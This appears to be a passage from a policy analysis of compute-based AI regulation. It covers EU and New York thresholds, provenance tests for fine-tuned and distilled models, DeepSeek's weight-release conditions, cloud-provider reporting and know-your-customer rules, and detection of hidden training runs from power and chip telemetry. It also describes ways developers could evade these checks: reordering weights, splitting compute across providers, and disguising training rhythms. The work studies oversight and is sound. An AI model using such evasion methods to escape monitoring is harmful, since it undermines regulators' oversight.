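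The law probably doesn't count the original model's training compute towards a company that modifies it, because counting it would produce strange results. The revenue test covers all of a company's revenue, including what it earns outside AI. If the original compute also counted, a supermarket chain that briefly fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model for customer service could become a large frontier developer and have to file a disclosure statement before using the model in New York. The office that administers the law could settle the question by rule.

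Most modifiers would stay out of New York's registry on either reading, because companies with revenues of $500 million or less do not have to file. A small firm that inherited the original compute would have to publish a transparency report when it released its version, but the office would not list the firm. The EU example above falls outside New York's law because C's version was trained with only 5.7 × 10^25 operations.

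A large developer that modifies its own frontier model has some say in whether the change requires a new transparency report. The bill requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new report, so two companies could make similar changes and reach different conclusions.

### Distillation

Distillation is harder to count than fine-tuning because the new model (the student) need not contain any of the original model's (the teacher's) weights. The student is usually smaller and can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

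The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended definition has no such clause. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations, and developers usually distil models to avoid using that much computation.

The EU's counting rules include the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher, so a student can stay far below the threshold. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so generating a trillion tokens of answers would take 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion weights on those answers would take another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP,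 or 13% of the EU threshold of 10^25.

More than three quarters of that total comes from generating the answers, and the developer could leave this part out of the total if the answers were publicly accessible. If the developer bought the answers from another company's online service, it might not know how many weights the teacher model had and would have to guess how much compute they took to generate.

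The one-third guideline probably does not apply to the student, because its developer has not modified the teacher. The developer would be the provider of a new general-purpose model in the lower class and would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the student despite its being below the threshold, but would first have to find out about it. If a company distils its own model, the Commission may not even consider the result a new model, because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins.

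### Comparing weights

A regulator who suspects that a published model descends from a registered one can compare their weights. A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and training never completely erases the effects of that starting point. Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University treat two models as independent if they started from separate sets of random numbers, and otherwise as related.

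Their main test examines the hidden units, the small processing elements inside each layer of a network. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In two independent models, the unit in position 17 of one has no special connection with the unit in position 17 of the other. Fine-tuning changes each unit somewhat but leaves it in the same position. For each layer, the test takes three steps:

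1. It measures the similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other.
2. It finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
3. It calculates how closely the pairing follows the units' original order.

If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position, whereas the pairing between independent models is random. The test combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely.

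Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models that share the architecture of the smallest Llama 2. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test identified all 69. The p-values they report for Llama 2 and its descendants were below 2 × 10^-308, the smallest number the software could handle. Llemma was among the models identified, so the test can work even when further training exceeds the Commission's one-third limit. They also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral with 70 billion weights, derives from Llama 2.

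The wide gap between related and unrelated pairs lets a regulator choose a very low false-alarm rate. If officials compared a suspect model with 10,000 others and treated any p-value below 0.01 as a match, they would expect about 100 false matches. With a cut-off of one in a billion, they would expect almost none and would still catch all the related pairs in this sample.

This test assumes that both models have the same architecture and that nobody has rearranged the weights to hide their origin. Someone can reorder a model's hidden units without changing its answers, and the test then fails. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust version, which pairs one model's units with the other's twice, using two different signals from inside each layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models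 are related.

The robust test also separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked when the researchers replaced individual layers of a model and retrained them from scratch, and it can compare models of different sizes. It identified which layers Meta had used from its 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to build a smaller one with 3 billion weights. The test's output behaves like a p-value in experiments, but there is no mathematical proof that its false-alarm rate is correct.

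Shared training data alone does not seem to produce a match. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. The robust test gave p-values between 0.027 and 0.81. A regulator using the common cut-off of 0.05 would have wrongly counted the lowest as a match, which is another reason to choose a much stricter cut-off.

Neither version is designed to detect distillation. A student model usually starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues classify it as independent of its teacher.

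### Comparing answers

Many companies offer their models only as an online service, so outsiders can see a model's answers but not its weights. Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and compare the first token of each reply. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as a famous line of poetry, because unrelated models would complete those identically. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

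μ = (number of matching replies) / (number of prompts)

No fixed value of μ proves descent, since heavy fine-tuning lowers it and unrelated models sometimes agree by chance. The researchers therefore also compare the suspect with control models that are not its parent. They conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

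On a collection of more than 600 models, the test achieved 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall, meaning that 5–10% of its positive results were wrong and it missed 10–20% of true descendants. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the models that registration laws are aimed at.

The precision would probably be much lower if a regulator screened models at random. Suppose a test flags 90% of descendants and 10% of unrelated models. In a sample of 100 descendants and 100 unrelated models, it would flag 90 descendants and 10 unrelated models, for a precision of 90%. Among 10,000 models of which only 100 were descendants, it would still flag 90 descendants but also 990 unrelated models, so only about one flagged model in twelve would be a descendant. The test is therefore better suited to checking a model that officials already have some reason to suspect.

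Zhu and colleagues also found that differences between models' next-token predictions did not reliably separate related pairs from unrelated ones. By this measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were. Nikolić and colleagues use control models and unpredictable prompts, which may avoid some of this problem. However, they acknowledge that extensive fine-tuning can hide a model's origin and that similar training data can produce false matches. They also did not test their method against a company that alters its model's replies to escape detection.

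*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier provenance methods for relying on cut-offs chosen by experiment, or for picking only the most similar candidate, and proposes a method with statistical guarantees. *Stemma* (2026) addresses a case closer to a regulator's, in which the investigator can see the probabilities the original model assigns to each possible next token, but only the text the suspect model produces. A developer that had registered a closed model could supply those probabilities without handing over the weights. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to defeat the test.

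### What a match would prove

A match between two sets of weights is strong evidence against a company's claim to have trained its model from scratch. It does not show which model came first, because the test gives a similar result if both descend from a third. A regulator would need release dates or company records to establish that. A match also does not identify who made the changes.

Ancestry tests do not measure compute, which is the more serious limitation for the EU's rules. A modifier becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and a test can give a p-value near zero after either an hour or several months of fine-tuning. The Commission would still need the modifier's hardware records or dataset size to estimate that compute.

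The absence of a match may be more useful for finding unreported training runs. If a very capable open-weight model appears and its weights match no known model, someone may have trained it from scratch, which would have taken a great deal of compute. Officials would then have a reason to look for the training run, but only a lead, because the model could also have been distilled from another model, derived from one whose weights are secret, or copied from a known model and modified to defeat the test.

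To run any of these tests, a regulator needs a model to compare with the suspect one. The weights of open models are public, but companies keep the weights of closed models private, so officials would have to ask the company to run the comparison or use a method that relies on the models' answers. A company that suspects a rival of copying its model would have reason to cooperate, but it would also want the test to find a match.

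### Recording a model's lineage

A registry could ask developers to name the model they started from and state how much compute they added, so that officials could add up successive modifications. In the example of firms A, B and C, suppose the limit applied to all the compute added since the last notified version. A would still be below the limit, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. B would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over a third of the original model's training compute, and would have to notify the Commission. The count would then start again with C.

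The rule would work only if A published its compute figure along with its weights, so that B knew how close it was to the limit. If every hobbyist had to file, the regulator would receive a very large number of entries about trivial changes. It would be better to require makers to attach a short statement of parentage and compute to any modified model they publish, and to file only when the running total passed the limit. Sites that host models could check for the statement.

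Lineage records would also help when someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a base model. Nikolić and colleagues give this as one of the main uses of ancestry testing, because an organisation that finds a security problem in one model needs to know which of its other models inherited it. A search of a registry that recorded parentage could identify those models in minutes, if they were listed.

Some of this information already exists in the EU. A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes and new training data, for instance by adding to the original model's documentation, and this will usually identify the parent model. But modifiers below the one-third limit have no such duty, and theirs are the models missing from the record.

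Developers would have little reason to be honest about distillation, because a company that trained its model on a rival's answers, against the rival's terms of use, would be admitting it in an official document. Officials could not use ancestry tests based on weights to disprove a false statement, and a test based on answers might not distinguish distillation from fine-tuning. A lineage field would be much more reliable for open-weight models, because officials could check a sample of entries against the weights.

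### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

The developer of the base model has the most control before it publishes the weights. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, posted a summary of its risk policy that set conditions for releasing weights. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the following day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, which relied on copies that users had saved.

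DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights but assesses publishing them separately from offering a model through its own service. The protections it builds into the service do not come with the weights, so it tests any model it plans to publish without them. The tests cover cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with others and assigns one of three levels:

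| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against defined "red lines" and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The same, and the analysis must show an adequate margin of safety |

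In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) describes the ethics committee's role. The committee has at least seven members, including people from DeepSeek's management, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The red lines follow a framework from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

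A policy like this could prevent more unregistered descendants than any rule for people who modify models, because outsiders can't fine-tune weights they don't have. But it is voluntary, DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internally, and some of the people who judge the risk have a commercial interest in the release. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Testing a model without the service's protections may still understate the risk, because others can retrain the model after its release to remove its learned refusals.

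The levels also depend on what other companies have published. If a competitor released the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, and DeepSeek could then publish it after a routine evaluation.

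## What cloud providers can see and report

A developer that hides a training run from the regulator still needs chips. Many developers rent them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers in its data centres. The provider keeps records of each rental, and the developer can't alter most of them. Officials could use those records to check what developers have declared, or to find developers that have declared nothing.

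### Records that providers already keep

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six companies in the industry. They found that providers already have most of the information an inspector would want about the size of a customer's workload, but almost none about its content.

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
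|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the work would probably slow down |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply |

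These records are more reliable on how much computing a customer used than on who the customer is. A customer may give false details about itself, but the provider bills it for every chip and hour it uses.

Providers also know how the chips are connected. In a large training run, each chip handles part of the model or part of the data and constantly exchanges results with the others, so the developer usually needs them in one place with very fast links. Heim and colleagues note that a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips on such a network is much more likely than others to be planning a large run. Few customers ask for that, so a provider looking for undeclared training could ignore almost all the rest.

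### From chips and days to FLOP

A provider can estimate a customer's compute with the same hardware method that the EU guidelines give developers:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p their peak speed, u their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve) and t the time in seconds. Take a customer that rents 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation. In one day they perform:

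10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The customer would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 in 29 days and New York's threshold of 10^26 in 289 days. In chip-days (one chip working for one day), the thresholds are about 290,000 and 2.9 million.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, and the peak speed from the manufacturer, but it is uncertain about utilisation. If utilisation is between 30% and 50%, the customer might reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after anywhere from 23 to 39 days. A cautious provider could assume that the chips always run at peak speed, in which case the customer can't cross the threshold before the twelfth day and the provider has no reason to ask about it earlier. The customer could still cross it sooner than that, because chips work faster on less precise numbers and the provider may not know which precision the customer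 has chosen.

Heim and colleagues also describe a more exact method based on hardware measurements. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips carry out, and the flow of data to and from memory gives a second estimate. Both methods produce only an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run.

### Why a large total may not mean a large run

If the customer in the example keeps its 10,000 chips for 60 days, it will use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It may use them to train one model with twice the compute of the EU threshold, or three models with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of which it has to notify. It may also train nothing and use the chips to answer questions from the public. At two operations per weight for each token and the same utilisation, the chips could process about 860 billion tokens a day with the 200-billion-weight model described earlier, which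 a popular service could plausibly need.

A provider's total can also be too low. If a developer splits a training run evenly between two providers, each may see less than 10^25 FLOP even though the whole run exceeds that amount.

A law requiring cloud providers to report every training run above a given number of FLOP would be hard to obey, because the provider would have to know what the chips were doing, how efficiently they did it and whether the customer was continuing the work elsewhere. It would be more practical to require a report whenever a customer rents more than a certain amount of connected computing capacity for more than a certain time, because the provider can read both figures from its contracts. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips already counts capacity across linked data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote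 Access* (2026) explains. The regulator would then have to work out which of the reported customers were training models.

Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to look different from other work because it keeps tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, moves data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet. They suggest that cloud providers ask each large customer what it intends to do, check the answer automatically against these signs and investigate mismatches. Researchers trained classifiers on records from a computing centre at MIT and could tell ten types of AI workload apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is good enough, partly because the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves under controlled conditions and partly because a false report to a regulator could have serious consequences.

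More recent results are better. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, using only readings that reveal nothing about the model or its data. Their classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads. As with the ancestry tests, most flags would be wrong if training were rare. Among 1,000 large jobs of which 20 were training, the classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 and about 30 others. A provider could accept this if it only asked customers about flagged jobs, but probably not if it reported every flag directly to the government.

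### Compute structuring

In compute structuring, an AI developer splits or alters its computing work so that no part of it triggers a rule. This is the equivalent of what investigators call structuring in banking, where some customers break up cash payments to stay below the amount that banks in many countries must report. A developer can spread the work over time, divide it among accounts or providers, or make training resemble something else.

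Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a way for providers to catch this. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers are able to host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record the chips, duration, data traffic and utilisation of each job without reading the customer's code.
- Providers know who their customers are.
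- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, if necessary with code numbers in place of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Heim and colleagues found that the second assumption is already largely true. The fourth is mostly an aspiration. Seferis and Fist think it would be technically easy but politically difficult, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. If fewer took part, a developer could do some of its training with a provider outside the scheme.

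The provider first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three limits or the customer declares it to be training. Any other job is classified as potential training if it exceeds one or two limits, and as something else if it exceeds none. The limit for total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs may be parts of a large one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

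The next step is to add up each customer's suspicious jobs, wherever they ran. Jobs that ran one after another count together, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed passes its own limit, someone inspects the customer.

The speed limit covers customers who have not yet reached the total. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 operations a second, the output of about 2,600 of the chips in the earlier example. A customer using more than that would trigger an immediate inspection, even if it split the work into many short jobs.

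Seferis and Fist give several reasons to think the method would work. It can flag some other workloads by mistake, as long as it doesn't miss training. Adding irrelevant activity to a training job doesn't reduce the operations, speed or connections that the training needs. Dividing a run into consecutive parts doesn't change its speed. If parts of a run happen at the same time in different clusters, the clusters normally have to send each other updates about as large as the model. Researchers have cut this traffic by a factor of about 500 for small models, but Seferis and Fist calculate that even a thousandfold cut would leave a frontier run with a regular, conspicuous flow of data.

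Seferis and Fist's argument is convincing about missed runs but less so about false alarms. They report no trial on real cloud records, and the rules as written would flag many innocent customers. Any company that used more than 2,600 of these chips for one job would be flagged, even if it was running a chatbot or simulating the climate. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the limit falls to about 260 chips. The method also adds consecutive jobs together without checking whether one continued the work of another, so a company that trained a new small model each month with 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold in ten months. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections to avoid missing any runs, because few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but much harder to defend for 10^25.

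A finer classifier could clear many of these customers, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was between 43% and 87% accurate on the hardest disguised workloads, which it had not been trained on. A provider that relied on it to dismiss alarms would therefore dismiss some real ones. The cruder limits are difficult to fool but leave inspectors with a lot of work.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the separate parts of a training run shared almost no data until the end. When they wrote, researchers had tried this only on models far smaller than frontier models. Techniques for dispersed training have improved since, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that they could allow frontier-scale runs without a large data centre.

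### Know-your-customer rules

To add up a customer's jobs, officials have to know which accounts belong to that customer. Evidence that the US Commerce Department collected in 2021 suggests that providers are not already obliged to verify identities, although Seferis and Fist believe they are. Companies told the department that providers had no common standard for what they collected before opening an account, and that they usually required a means of payment and an email address, which does not identify the owner of a company.

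Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same for AI computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The burden could be small, since only a few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company. A provider could also refuse to supply a large cluster until the customer showed that it had notified the regulator. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* notes, in discussing export controls, that control over a physical chip largely ends at the first sale, while a provider can keep restricting who uses a rented one.

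The United States came close to adopting such rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require American cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, internet addresses, and payment and contact details, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. For a corporate customer, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. They would have to demand the same checks from foreign resellers and stop supplying any that refused.

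The draft would also require a cloud company to tell the department within 15 days about any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in training a large model with capabilities useful for cyber-attacks. The department would define such models later, possibly by their compute. The company would report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights.

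The duty depended on what the cloud company knew, but the draft defined knowledge broadly. It included awareness of a high probability that something was happening, and officials could infer that awareness if a company had deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that rented 10,000 linked chips to a foreign AI company for a month could hardly have claimed not to know their purpose. The civil penalty could reach twice the value of the transaction. At $2 per chip per hour, the 290,000 chip-days needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, and the provider would risk a fine of up to $28 million.

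The draft left a large gap in detecting unreported training runs because it covered only foreign customers. An American developer could have rented any number of chips from an American provider without triggering a report. The 2023 executive order required that developer to report its own training, but nobody else would have checked. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommended extending the scheme to domestic customers.

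The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected on other grounds. It argued that the draft had no coherent scope and gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check would involve. The definition of a cloud service was wide enough to include companies that only store copies of websites or translate web addresses, which has little to do with training AI. Others had told the department in 2021 that sophisticated criminals would get round identity checks, and that customers might move to foreign providers.

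The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The identity checks are based on an executive order of January 2021, but the duty to report training came from the 2023 order, which is no longer in force. The department would probably need a new legal basis to revive the reporting duty. Neither the EU's notification rules nor New York's disclosure statement puts a comparable duty on cloud companies. For now, officials in both places would usually have to ask a provider for its records, and would need a reason before they could ask.

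### Privacy and trade secrets

Reports based on billing records would not include code, training data or conversations with users, but they could still reveal commercial secrets. A competitor could use the size and dates of a training run to estimate roughly how capable the next model will be and when to expect it, and some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves. Seferis and Fist's code numbers would offer limited protection, because so few companies rent tens of thousands of chips that anyone in the industry could guess who they were. Reporting only to the regulator would be safer, because it could add up the figures without showing them to other providers.

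The regulator would then have detailed information about the whole industry's plans. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who could be trusted to verify it and how they would keep it secure. They recommend collecting as little as possible, for example whether a run has passed a threshold but not the data used in it. They also expect companies to resist sharing even harmless information, and cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court decided whether the government could compel Apple to cooperate.

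The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches by the government. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers whether the amendment would restrict these schemes. Courts might treat a cloud company as an agent of the government if it had no reason of its own to monitor its customers. But US law often gives less protection to information that someone has already given to a business, which could include figures on computing use, though not encrypted content. A scheme that relied on bills and maintenance records would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that made providers take new measurements solely for the government.

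Some facts can't be determined from such records, including whether a run continued the training of an existing model. Many recent chips have a protected area that can confirm what software ran on them without disclosing other information. Developers might use it to prove particular facts to a regulator. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested this in commercial data centres, and Seferis and Fist say that building the necessary features into chips and servers would take two to four years.

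### Providers with a stake in the run

A cloud provider earns money from the runs it would have to report. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.9 million chip-days needed to reach New York's threshold would bring in about $140 million. Under a voluntary scheme, a provider that questioned customers about their runs might lose that business to one that did not, which would put the most careful companies at a disadvantage. A legal duty on all providers would remove much of this disadvantage, but only where the law applied.

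The conflict is greater when the provider also owns part of the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, while also supplying them with computing. The Commerce Department's draft includes an example of such an arrangement, in which an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud service. If the company has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model of the kind covered, it has to file a report like any other provider. This closes a gap in the wording, but an investor that would lose money if a regulator intervened may still be slow to conclude that the developer will do this.

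Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so there may be no customer, contract or bill, and a law about cloud services might not apply. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. Legislators could require the division that runs the data centres to report the AI division's work as it would an outside customer's. The information would exist, because any company with tens of thousands of chips has to track which teams use them.

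When the same management is responsible for a developer's declaration and for the cloud provider's records that officials use to check it, those records are not independent evidence. That management could also control the measuring instruments. Rahman and Tajdari's method works on a customer who rents chips because the provider takes the readings. If the owner of the chips is itself under suspicion, they say, the chips need built-in protection to stop the owner from switching off the readings or falsifying them. Without that protection, a regulator would need evidence from outside the company or the right to send in its own inspectors.

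## Detecting training from power, chip data and network traffic

When a developer owns its data centre, a regulator needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. Researchers have proposed measuring the data centre's electricity use, the activity of its chips and the data that enters and leaves it. Most of them were considering treaties between rival states, so they assume that the operator may try to cheat. A national regulator could use the same methods, although neither the EU's notification rules nor New York's disclosure statement requires them.

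### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide an inspector's work into checking the computing that an operator has declared and ruling out computing that it hasn't. They then split each half in two:

| Computing | Inspector's task | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Check that the declaration is accurate | A developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 3 × 10^25 |
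| Declared | Check that the work follows the rules | A developer honestly reports a model that has skipped a required test |
| Undeclared | Account for all computing in known data centres | A site that supposedly runs only a chatbot also trains a model |
| Undeclared | Rule out unknown data centres | A developer trains a model at a site that no inspector knows of |

A developer that wants to avoid detection will choose whichever violation is hardest to catch, so the system is only about as reliable as the weakest of the four checks. Accurate meters in every known data centre would achieve little if developers could easily build others in secret.

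Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This spares small users, but a developer could stay just below the threshold on two of these checks and exceed it overall. They suggest a lower threshold for each check, such as half the overall threshold.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the known capacity of a data centre is explained by its declared uses. The simplest version compares chip-hours. An inspector counts the chips and measures how long they were active, for example with an electricity meter on the supply to each server. The inspector then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

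chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The main difficulty is utilisation, which can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume a high figure, because an operator that worked more efficiently than assumed could use the saved hours for other work.

The cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose it runs at 40% utilisation and the operator honestly declares all of its work, about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If the inspector assumes 50%, the declared work explains:

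1.04 × 10^25 / (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 5.8 million chip-hours

The other 1.4 million chip-hours, a fifth of the total, look undeclared even though the operator has hidden nothing. A developer using that many chip-hours a month at 50% utilisation could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. Inspectors who ignored gaps of this size could therefore miss a run that the law covers, but investigating every gap would burden many honest operators. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar projects have achieved, and helping operators to reach that level.

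Inspectors would also need to check that the declared work is real, because an operator could invent jobs to account for missing hours. They could choose random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on trusted computers and check that the results roughly match. These methods have had only limited testing, and they require access to the developer's code, data and weights. Baker and colleagues propose keeping this material in a secured cluster and releasing only a little information, such as whether the developer passed.

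Registry entries would not be enough for this kind of accounting, because an EU notice covers only the compute that counts towards one model. To explain all its chip-hours, an operator would also have to declare its experiments, customer services and any work for other companies.

### What total energy use can show

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that electricity use gives inspectors a poor estimate of how much computing an operator has done. The energy needed for one operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the chip's voltage and the data it is processing, all of which the operator controls. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

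They calculate β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the reading can't rule out, as a share of the data centre's capacity. The main part of the formula is:

β ≈ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least a hidden one might need. Suppose declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation needs between 1 and 1.5 picojoules, and a hidden one needs at least 1. The reading is then consistent with hidden work equal to 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) / 1, or 25% of capacity. The full formula adds the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and limits the hidden work to what would fit in the chips' remaining time.

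Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and found a worst-case β of 1.16. This can exceed the chip's full capacity because they count capacity at the declared precision, and chips work faster at lower precision. The figure combines worst-case values that may never occur together, but they also found a schedule of work that could hide at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most extensive additional checks, such as repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions, β fell to 0.059.

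If those shares also applied to the cluster of 10,000 chips, a hidden run of 10^25 operations would take 28 days at a β of 0.41 and more than six months at 0.059. A site with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about 20 days even at 0.059. Measuring total energy is therefore a useful check on a small site, but it can't rule out a large hidden run at a big one.

### The rhythm of training

The pattern of electricity use over time may reveal more than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions don't share a rhythm like this, because requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

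Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method to find this rhythm with a single meter on a data centre's supply. The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. They therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency changes:

1. The meter records the site's power for five minutes.
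2. Software divides the record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping about.
4. If the path's score is above a set limit, the software reports training.

The score is:

V = (S − J) / N

S is the sum, over all N frames, of how far the signal on the path stands above the typical level in its frame, measured on a logarithmic scale. J is the penalty for changes in frequency, one point for each step of 1/16 Hz. A training run scores highly because one strong signal persists from frame to frame. Random fluctuations can be just as strong for a moment, but the path would have to keep changing frequency to follow them, which increases J.

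Kimpson and colleagues set the limit so that 1% of five-minute records containing no training run would exceed it. On simulated records, their method found every unconcealed run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A standard test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate dropped to 33%. A billing meter that recorded consumption every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm altogether.

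Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. The method still found at least 95% of the runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute records, but a large run lasts for weeks, and weak evidence from many records can add up. When they combined successive records, they caught 44% of these disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. They designed the combined test to raise a false alarm for no more than 0.1% of innocent runs. Almost all the disguised runs still undetected after a day would have escaped even if the test had continued indefinitely.

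In a small experiment, a developer using this disguise needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model, or 81% more after careful tuning. With 93% more compute, a run that would normally occupy the 10,000 chips for 29 days would take 56. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not a government or a developer with chips to spare. The experiment used a language model with only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed for frontier models could be quite different.

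All the detection rates come from simulated electricity records. Kimpson and colleagues used real hardware, a single A100 chip, only to measure the overhead of concealment. They based the simulated training on published descriptions of real data centres, but had to make their own assumptions about power use when chips serve customers. The false-alarm rates depend on this part of the simulation, which they have not compared with real records.

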